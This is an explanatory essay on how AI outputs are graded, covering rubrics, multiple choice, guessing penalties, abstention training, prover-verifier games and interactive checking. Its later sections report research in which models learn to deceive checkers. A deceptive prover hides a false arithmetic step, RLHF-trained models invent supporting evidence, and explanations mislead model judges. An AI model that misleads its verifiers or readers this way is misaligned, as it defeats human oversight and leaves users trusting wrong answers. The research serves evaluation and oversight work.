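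Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A fuller method, which also cancels a group's points when a reply has a fault such as delaying urgent care, raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8. The untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1, although its cautious replies left out much of what the detailed rubrics required.

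In the fuller method, the judge gives one verdict on a whole group, which brings back items with several requirements. Mahmoud and colleagues found such items to be the most common source of wrong acceptances. It may be safer to have the judge decide each item separately and a program combine the verdicts.

Another remedy gives no credit until an answer meets a minimum number of items. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. To set the minimum, they asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The average answer met only 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so the minimum became 10. If s is the number of criteria met, the credit for s of 10 or more is:

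- credit = (s − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 of the 30 criteria scores 0%, one that meets 15 scores 29%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. Eleven leading models met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% under this rule.

The physicians met about 34% of the criteria, fewer than any of the models. The comparison isn't exact, because a model judge graded the models. Physicians may also simply write shorter answers, so the scores don't show that the models were better doctors. The minimum doesn't solve this problem, because all 30 criteria count equally and an answer can pass without meeting the most important one.

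The strictest rule requires every item to pass. PhysicianBench, one of the benchmarks in the InclusionMed index, gives an AI agent 100 tasks with electronic health records. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and a task counts as a success only if all of its checkpoints pass. An easy item can't make up for a serious failure under this rule, but the checker's errors accumulate. Suppose a perfect answer has 20 items and the judge wrongly rejects each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others:

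- average score = 97%
- chance that all 20 items pass = 0.97²⁰ = 54%

The strict rule is therefore better suited to items a program can check reliably. For other work, it makes sense to require a pass only on the few items where failure would be serious, have a person check those if no program can, and add up the scores on the rest.

### When every item passes and the memo is still wrong

Suppose the grant letter to the library also contains the sentence "This funding is for twelve months and cannot be renewed." The memo doesn't mention it. The calculation is right, every quotation is exact and supports its claim, and the memo describes an alternative fairly. The memo could pass every item that the program and the model judge check, yet the council would have no money for Sunday opening after the first year.

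The failure begins with an omission, which is hard to catch because there is no sentence to check. Someone could add an item about how long the funding lasts, but only after thinking of the problem. Even then, if the item is one of ten worth equal points, a memo that leaves out the time limit can still score 90%.

The conclusion also goes further than the evidence. A grant of £35,000 supports opening on Sundays for a year, but not permanently. The survey has a similar weakness if the library questioned only existing visitors, since their answers are little evidence of what the rest of the town thinks. The recommendation may not follow from the claims together, even if each claim matches its quotation.

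The council could add an item on whether the recommendation follows from the evidence. A checker has to read the whole memo and weigh its parts to decide this, so the item is nearly as hard as the original question. It is still worth including because the other items already cover the arithmetic and the quotations.

The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests having readers compare a random sample of whole memos without the rubric, as a further safeguard. If readers often prefer memos with lower scores, the rubric probably needs new items or different weights. The readers also need the source documents, because the memo alone doesn't show that the grant runs out.

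## Turning open questions into closed ones, and what is lost

With a rubric, the model writes freely and a judge ticks the boxes. Multiple choice copies the mark form more literally. The model picks one of a few finished answers, and a program can read the choice as easily as a scanner reads a bubble. The hard work falls to whoever writes the options and decides which is right, and the model no longer has to produce its own answer.

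### Training a model to pick the better response

RLVR needs an answer key, which tasks such as creative writing don't have. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, get around this as follows:

1. They take a prompt and two responses from an existing dataset that records which response is better.
2. A program puts the responses in random order and labels them A and B.
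3. The model reads all three texts, reasons about them and puts a letter in a box.
4. A rule compares the letter with the recorded preference and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

They made about 20,000 questions in this way and dropped those the model answered too easily. Training on these questions alone made the model's responses very short, probably because it only had to choose a letter. To prevent this, the researchers added about 1,000 open prompts. The model wrote full responses to these, which a reward model scored by predicting how much people would like them. This part of the training had a weight of only 0.1.

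The table compares the method with training that used the reward model throughout. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and following instructions:

| Model | Before training | Reward model only | Mostly multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

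The last model, which gained least over the reward model, is the only one without built-in reasoning. Nearly half of the first model's 3.29-point advantage comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. Most of the seven benchmarks also use models as judges, so the evaluation still relies on the kind of judge that the method removes from training.

The multiple-choice questions don't explain all of the gain either. With the same multiple-choice questions, the first model scored 35.60 when the 1,000 open prompts came from the same datasets as the questions, and 40.76 when they came from a broader collection. That change made more difference than the choice between the two training methods. Still, the method was also ahead with the narrower prompts, by 1.75 points.

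Zhang and colleagues believe the model learns what makes one response better than another and applies this to its own writing. As evidence, they report that the first model reached only 33.77 when trained on the same ranked pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes the preferred response more likely. But that run apparently left out the open prompts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the multiple-choice format.

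The method also requires that a person or another model has already ranked the responses. If the raters preferred long answers to accurate ones, the rule will enforce that preference without error. The key records only which response is better, so the correct option can still be a poor response. A random guess also earns the reward half the time, regardless of the reasoning that comes before it.

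### Questions that models can answer without seeing them

The options themselves can give the answer away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It did far better than chance on new items:

| Benchmark | Blind guess (%) | Right from the options alone (%) |
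|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 51 |

Wrong options often differ from right ones in some regular way, and sometimes the right one is the odd one out. Adding options doesn't necessarily help. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, increasing the total from four to ten. This lowered the chance of a lucky guess, but the Qwen model still found the right option slightly more often than on MMLU.

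These results show how much information about the answer the options contain, but not how much of it a model under test uses. Without the special training, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also see the question may answer it without using that information.

Chandak and colleagues recommend hiding the options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the right option. They call this answer matching, and it amounts to a model judge with an answer key. To compare it with other methods, they used Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

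- π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A π of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On competition maths, agreement with a rule-based check of the model's free answers was:

| Method | π |
|---|---|
| The model picks one of the options | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without a key | 0.72 |
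| A small Qwen model compares the free answer with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the free answer with the key | 0.98 |

In 85% of the errors multiple choice made, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer (a false acceptance). The rule used as the standard also makes mistakes, so a π of 0.98 doesn't mean that almost all the verdicts were true. But people also graded free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the better matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The graders used the same reference answers as the models, so this test can't reveal errors in those answers.

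Changing the format also changed how the models ranked. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while several commercial chat models rose. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60%. These models are now old, but a benchmark that newer models have nearly solved as multiple choice may still be hard when they have to write the answers.

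Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in these tests. Given options, models usually solved the problem first and then, if their answer wasn't on the list, tried again or went through the options one by one. The added length cost more than the extra call to a matching model that answer matching requires.

The method needs a question with one right answer, and many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options. Removing such questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and maths questions. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. That matters more in training, where a model can learn to exploit the matcher's errors, than in a one-off test.

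### Do written and multiple-choice exams measure the same ability?

*Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023) combined 102 studies that compared closed questions with open ones. The average correlation between people's scores in the two formats was 0.67 overall and 0.85 for quantitative knowledge. Scores on closed questions had a correlation of 0.80 with scores on short written answers, but only 0.46 with scores on essays.

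Squaring the correlations shows that multiple-choice scores share 64% of their variation with short-answer scores and 21% with essay scores. A multiple-choice test is therefore a reasonable substitute for a short-answer test but a poor one for an essay. But part of the gap may come from marking, because examiners disagree about essays, which lowers the correlation even if both formats measure the same ability.

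The formats look more alike after allowing for such measurement errors. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a review of medical exams, cites a meta-analysis by Rodriguez that found a correlation between the two formats of 0.92 when both used the same question and 0.85 when they didn't. Breuer and colleagues give the meta-analysis's uncorrected average as 0.67, so the higher figures are presumably corrected for unreliable scores.

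Another argument for closed questions is that they cost less to score. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, quotes a study of Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. In that study, 75 minutes of multiple choice were as reliable as 185 minutes of written questions, which cost about 300 times as much to score. The study found "no good measurement reason" to include written questions, though this was based on a limited sample.

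Even if both formats rank people similarly, they don't show the same level of knowledge. The American Board of Pathology asked candidates four questions, first with a blank to fill in and later with options. Procop, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of free-response and multiple-choice questions*, report the percentages of right answers. The middle column shows what to expect if everyone who missed the written question guessed blindly among the options:

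| Question | Written | Written plus blind guessing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of an abnormal pregnancy | 73.5 | 80.1 | 91.6 |
| Type of kidney tumour | 79.0 | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| Purpose of a statistical method | 3.3 | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| Binding site of an antibody | 64.7 | 71.8 | 90.0 |

Blind guessing could explain most of the difference on the statistical question. It explains less than half on the other three, so many candidates must have recognised the answer or ruled out the alternatives on those. The written questions may also have looked harder than they were, because they could only earn extra credit and some candidates left them blank.

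Some of the written answers also made Procop and colleagues doubt whether one question was clearly worded. A candidate who misunderstands a multiple-choice question still has to mark one of the printed options, so the examiners may never notice the problem.

According to Chandak and colleagues, Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick alternative to marking essays, about two decades before IBM's first mark reader. Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts. Scanners made the format practical for very large numbers of people. *Lessons From the Past*, a history of American testing, credits scanning and scoring technology with making mass tests more efficient and reliable. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook, notes that newcomers might overlook how much the optical scanner affected testing in the second half of the twentieth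 century. When one format costs so much less to mark, examiners and developers of AI benchmarks have a strong reason to prefer questions that fit it.

### What a blind guess earns

Without a penalty, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer cancels this gain (1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0). A candidate who knows 40 of 60 answers and guesses the rest averages 45 points without the penalty and 40 with it, the same score as leaving the other 20 blank. With k options, the penalty that cancels the gain is 1/(k − 1) of a point.

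The penalty doesn't discourage every guess. A candidate who can rule out one of the four options earns 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point on average by guessing among the other three. This is reasonable, since ruling out an option takes some knowledge.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading teaches language models to guess. Under such grading, as on the AIME, a blank earns no more than a wrong answer. Developers choose and train models partly by these scores, so a model that always guesses looks better than one that admits it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

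OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns show their scores per 100 questions with different penalties for a wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty 1/3 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −1 | −51 |
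| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | 13 | −4 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher despite giving almost three times as many of them. Deducting one twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

Some exams have long used such penalties, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the SAT. A few AI benchmarks now use them too. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank, so a model that answers every question and gets half right scores zero.

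Better scoring addresses only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model's initial training on text produces some false statements, even if the text contains no errors. A penalty can deter a guess only if the model can recognise it as a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer may instead repeat a familiar misconception, which the model may state with confidence.

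### Telling the model what a mistake costs

A candidate can weigh the risk of guessing only if the exam states the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty in every question put to a model. If a right answer scores 1 and a blank scores 0, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only above a 50% chance of being right, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Giving credit for a blank has the same effect. Scores of 1 for a right answer, 3/4 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer create the same incentive as 1, 0 and −3.

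In a test of a simple precaution, four leading models of late 2025 answered each question twice and withheld their answer if the two versions disagreed. When the question didn't mention scoring, the precaution lowered the accuracy of all four models, Gemini 3 Pro's from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1, it raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. So a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a precaution that prevented many wrong answers.

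The four models left more blanks as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by leaving every question blank.

Smaller models hardly seem to use the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, the threshold made little difference to whether they gave it.

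A model that leaves many blanks therefore isn't necessarily weighing the risk. Developers can apply the threshold outside the model, with a program that withholds any answer whose estimated chance of being right is too low. This creates a reject zone, but it depends on good estimates. In Moon's tests, the program clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. At 75%, it did worse than that line when the estimates had been adjusted on a different set of questions.

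Training can also reward a model for leaving a question blank. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward matters because it can also discourage attempts that would have helped the model learn. If a blank earns 0.25, a model that is right 10% of the time on a hard question scores better by declining, but so does a model that is right 20% of the time and might have improved with practice. Moon cites a study in which this kind of training could produce a model that declined every question.

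### A research idea, an essay, advice and a forecast

Penalties and blanks improve a closed question, but some tasks are hard to close in the first place.

A biologist might ask for a new experiment on why honeybee colonies die in winter. The good answers can't be listed beforehand, because the biologist wants an idea that nobody has had. If the model has to choose among four proposals, it can't get credit for a better fifth one. Answer matching has the same problem, since it needs a reference answer. Wei's request for a Dutch soccer player also has too many right answers to list, but anyone can quickly look up a name, while judging a proposed experiment requires asking an expert or running it.

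Slots can still hold parts of the proposal, such as the hypothesis, the number of colonies, the cost and the result that would refute the hypothesis. A program can check that the budget adds up and that there are enough colonies to detect the expected effect. A search may turn up an earlier study of the same idea, although finding none doesn't prove that the idea is new.

An essay on whether a city should ban cars from its centre has to be judged as a whole, because each paragraph may be sound on its own while the fourth contradicts the first. Choosing between two complete essays handles this better than a rubric, because the reader compares whole arguments. But the reader will pick a winner even when both essays are bad, and someone who can pick the better essay can't necessarily write one. The writer could put the main claim, the strongest objection and the sources in separate slots, so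 that a reader would know what the essay is supposed to argue and could check whether it does.

An answer key can't give one right letter for a question that asks for advice, because the right answer depends on who is asking. Suppose two people each want to borrow £200,000 and pay only the interest for now. A fixed rate of 5% costs £10,000 a year. A variable rate of 4% costs £8,000, but would cost £14,000 if it rose to 7%. Someone with £20,000 a year to spare can take that risk, while someone with £1,000 to spare probably can't.

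Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, so one penalty can't suit every question. Here it helps to have the person asking fill in the form. If the borrower enters their income, savings and plans, a program can calculate the payments at several interest rates and show which ones the borrower could afford, but the borrower still decides how much risk to accept.

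A forecast fits a slot easily. The model can write "70%" for rain in Paris tomorrow, and any program can read it. The outcome isn't known until a day later, and even then one dry day doesn't show that 70% was wrong. A checker has to collect many 70% forecasts and see whether it rained on about 70% of those days. If 70% is correct and the days are independent, it would normally rain on 61 to 79 days out of 100, so the checker would miss small errors in the forecasts.

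The scoring rule matters here too. If the slot allows only "rain" or "no rain", a model that thinks rain is 70% likely will write the same word as one that is certain. With a number, a checker can use the squared error, where rain counts as 1, no rain as 0 and a lower score is better. A model that believes 70% can expect these scores:

- if it writes 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- if it writes 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30
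- if it writes 50%: 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25

The model scores best by writing its actual estimate. Scoring works well for tomorrow's weather, but nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades. A forecaster can add slots for related events in the next year or two. These provide some evidence sooner, but being right about them doesn't guarantee being right about 2050.

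## Free text written for a weaker checker

Some answers need several paragraphs of argument and lose too much when a form breaks them up. The writer can still make them easier to check by showing every step in an order a reader can follow. Developers can train a model to do this by having it write for a reader much weaker than itself. As with a mark form, the writer adapts to a simple reader, but nobody prescribes the layout or wording.

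### A helpful prover, a deceptive prover and a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI developed this kind of training using school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. Depending on its prompt, the prover tries either to write a right solution that the verifier accepts (the helpful role) or to get a wrong one accepted (the deceptive role).

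Each round of training works as follows:

1. The verifier learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using examples from the starting model and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems in both roles, and a program compares the final answers with a key.
3. A convincing solution earns a reward if it fits the role, which means right for the helpful prover and wrong for the deceptive one. A solution that convinces the verifier less than the average for its group gets a fixed penalty.
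4. The new solutions join the verifier's examples. Both models then go back to their original state, so the next round differs only in what the verifier learns from.

In an example from a late round, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The deceptive prover adds up the rooms correctly, then writes that 1,150 / 400 is 3.25, rounds up to 4 gallons and concludes that each flatmate pays $100. The division gives 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each. The false step is easy to miss because the rest of the solution is sound.

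Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's solutions checkable if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: the helpful prover always writes a right solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even when a deceptive prover of the same kind wrote it.

Unlike a certificate's checker, a trained verifier has no proof that it is sound, so the researchers attacked theirs with newly trained deceptive provers and counted how many training steps each needed to fool it. The number generally rose from round to round. A verifier that resists these attacks may still have weaknesses they didn't expose.

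The verifier also has to be the right size. Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, while a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. But they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

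### Accuracy and human readers

The researchers also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

To see whether people had the same trouble as small verifiers, the researchers gave solutions to 75 paid assessors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one and made almost 16,000 judgements in total. The assessors became slower and less accurate as the training for correctness went on. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, although the prover solved many more problems.

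This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. The paper has weaker evidence that people also found the deceptive solutions harder to judge over time. It comes from a pilot in which ten assessors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

The gain in legibility came with a loss of accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. It resembles the format tax because in both cases the model has to work out the answer and present it in the same text.

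Newer reasoning models show a weaker form of the same tension. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. Across 12 reasoning models, accuracy correlated at −0.39 with how much the reasoning helped the small models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and easy to follow. Its reasoning was among the longest and most repetitive, which may bother a human reader more than a small model.

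### One model solves and another translates

Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work between two models to avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is also trained to make its solutions easy to check. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a solver only to get right answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's solution and rewrote the solution for a small verifier. A deceptive translator also received the right answer, so that it could argue for a wrong one.

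Suppose that in this game the verifier commits to its way of scoring and the translators then respond as well as they can. Kim and Lee prove that the outcome is stable exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is right, and no text with a wrong answer can fool the verifier. The solver may still be wrong, because this version of completeness covers only the problems the solver gets right.

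The theorem shows that the rewards favour the intended result, but not that training will reach it. It also does not limit the verifier's ability. A verifier that worked out every answer itself and ignored the translation would satisfy the theorem, so evidence that a weak reader benefits has to come from experiments.

On 1,024 test problems, the accuracy was:

| Model | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
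| Starting model | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
| One prover doing both jobs | 22.3 |

The translator preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with the single prover is less convincing because that prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of its low score. The models were also small and old, with Llama 2 as solver and translator. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check.

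Training keeps the translation faithful to the solution by comparing their final answers. A translation with a different answer gets a fixed penalty, and in the test 99.8% of translations kept the solver's answer. Training doesn't compare the steps, so the translator could discard the solver's argument and write another one that ends in the same number.

If the new argument is valid, it is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the number is right. The change matters to a reader who wants to know how the solver works, but the solver's own text might not reveal that either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models based their answers on a hint in the prompt and never mentioned the hint in their reasoning.

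The solver's mistakes are a more serious problem. It was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and a faithful translator has to keep those wrong answers. Ideally the translation would make the mistake easy to see, but the reward doesn't encourage this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that is less convincing to the verifier than average loses a fixed 2 points. One that is more convincing than average loses points in proportion to its lead, which can't exceed about 1.7 in groups of four on the scale Kim and Lee use. The translator therefore does best when its translation is slightly more convincing than average, and worst when it exposes the error.

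### Does a justification help a reader catch errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure directly whether the text that accompanies an answer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They first record whether a reader judges the bare answer correctly, and then whether a reader who also sees the justification does. This gives four groups of answers:

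| | Judged correctly without the justification | Judged wrongly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The reader should still accept it | The reader should now accept it |
| Wrong answer | The reader should still reject it | The reader should now reject it |

Balanced verifiability is the average share of correct judgements across the four groups, with each group counting equally. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly but has a balanced score of only (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

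In a small study, 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is four judgements out of 152, which shows no benefit and no clear harm.

The remaining results come from three language models that acted as judges in place of human readers and agreed with the students only moderately. Later stages of training raised accuracy by up to 56 percentage points on school maths but left the balanced score almost unchanged. For one model, Tulu 3.1, the judges caught 71.7% of the wrong answers they had missed without the justification, but 60.2% after a further stage of Direct Preference Optimization. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the justifications of wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

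Among seven models, the most accurate also tended to have the lowest balanced scores. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to find them. The measure only partly accounts for this, by separating answers the judge could assess unaided from those it couldn't.

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. The table gives the lowest and highest change in the balanced score, which started between 0.63 and 0.78:

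| Rewriting method | School maths | Competition maths | Exam questions (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps, formal style or simpler language | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other solutions | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Fact-check by a stronger model | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

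Changing only the style did not reliably help, and on school maths it always hurt. In the second method, a model compares the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and marks where they disagree. This works for maths, where a disagreement between calculations often reveals a slip. It doesn't work reliably for factual claims, possibly because the other attempts can't show which claim is true. For facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to check each claim before the rewriting model could flag the doubtful ones.

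Both successful methods therefore do part of the checking and give the reader the result. The gain from the fact-check depends on a stronger model, and there is none when the writer is already the best model available.

Zhu and colleagues also took the responses a model was least confident about and rewrote them to sound unsure. The gains were usually below 0.02, and hedging every response often did as well as hedging only those. The models' confidence did not predict their mistakes well enough.

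Layout can matter more for people than these results suggest. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 participants the same kind of school maths solutions as plain text or in one of three interactive forms. Participants detected 73.5% of the errors with plain text and 85.6% with a diagram that linked each quantity to the next, which also took them about seven seconds less per question. Each wrong solution contained a planted error, so there was a particular false step to find. The study suggests that a clear layout helps people find an error visible on the page, but it is a poor test of whether they would accept correct solutions, because nine in ten solutions in its collection were wrong.

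### When text becomes persuasive instead of checkable

The instructions on a mark form specify which marks count, and anyone can measure whether a mark complies. Prover-verifier training has no such specification because the verifier learns from examples what to accept, so we can say at most that a text will probably pass. The form also separates reading a mark from judging the answer. Darkening the mark next to C doesn't make C more likely to match the key, but making an explanation more fluent can get a wrong answer past a verifier.

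Training on human approval can produce this effect without anyone intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model with rewards that imitated human ratings of its answers about long passages. People with three minutes per question accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards, although the model hardly improved at the task. It learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. In programming, where the reward was for passing two simple tests, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points, and the programs became harder to read.

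Model judges are open to the same influence, even from ordinary explanations. In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images:

| What the judge saw besides the image and the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4 | 23.3 |
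| A plain explanation | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but did not clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the change. Empty phrases that only looked like an explanation did not have this effect. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

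The deceptive prover and the answer key are meant to guard against persuasion. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right, it could learn to exploit the verifier until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. Training the verifier on these failures made them appear later. But the method needs problems with known answers. For a policy memo or a new research idea, developers would have to hope that habits learned on maths carry over. The experiments didn't test this, because they used only a single set of school maths problems.

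### Asking for details on a limited budget

A reader can also resist persuasion by ignoring how good an argument sounds and judging it only by the checks it passes. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when this is enough for a person who couldn't have produced the answer and has limited time to examine it.

Their main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser first lists everything that must hold, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. The review then runs as follows:

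1. The organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries.
2. The organiser compares these entries with the original records and checks the times.
3. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. If it passes, an evidence score that started at 1 goes up. The organiser accepts the schedule once the score reaches a limit, and rejects it if time runs out first.

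Let d be the chance that a properly executed check exposes a false claim, and c the chance that the person executes it properly. Then:

- chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × d
- each pass multiplies the score by 1 / (1 − c × d)

If the organiser accepts a claim only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds however the model answers, as long as c and d are not overestimates. The organiser may also follow up on suspicious entries, but follow-up questions count as evidence only if the organiser keeps making random checks with a probability fixed in advance.

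More checks protect better against false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the model may supply the wrong record or the person may misread a time. If, in each check, the model supplies the right record with probability at least a and the person reads the time correctly with probability at least c, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ.

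Many small checks beat one large check when each is so much easier that the person hardly ever gets it wrong. The gain has to outweigh the smaller effort available for each check and the need for a true claim to pass them all. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The person can redo the whole multiplication, or run five short random tests that each expose a wrong product at least half the time. With the same total effort, their figures are:

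| | One full multiplication | Five short tests | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% | 5% |
| True claim accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% | 90% |

The full multiplication would be perfect if the person never made a mistake, but the example assumes a 6.2% chance of one. The short tests meet both targets, although they are slightly worse for true claims. The full multiplication would also meet both targets if it took half the mental load that Zhang and colleagues assume.

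Small checks can also be too weak. If a schedule has 100 requirements and only one fails, a random check picks the failing one 1% of the time. With c at 0.9, each passed check multiplies the score by only 1 / 0.991, so reaching 20 takes 332 passed checks. Checking every requirement once would take 100 checks, but at that error rate it would still miss the conflict one time in ten. Random checks work best when a false claim causes errors in many places, as a wrong product does in the short tests.

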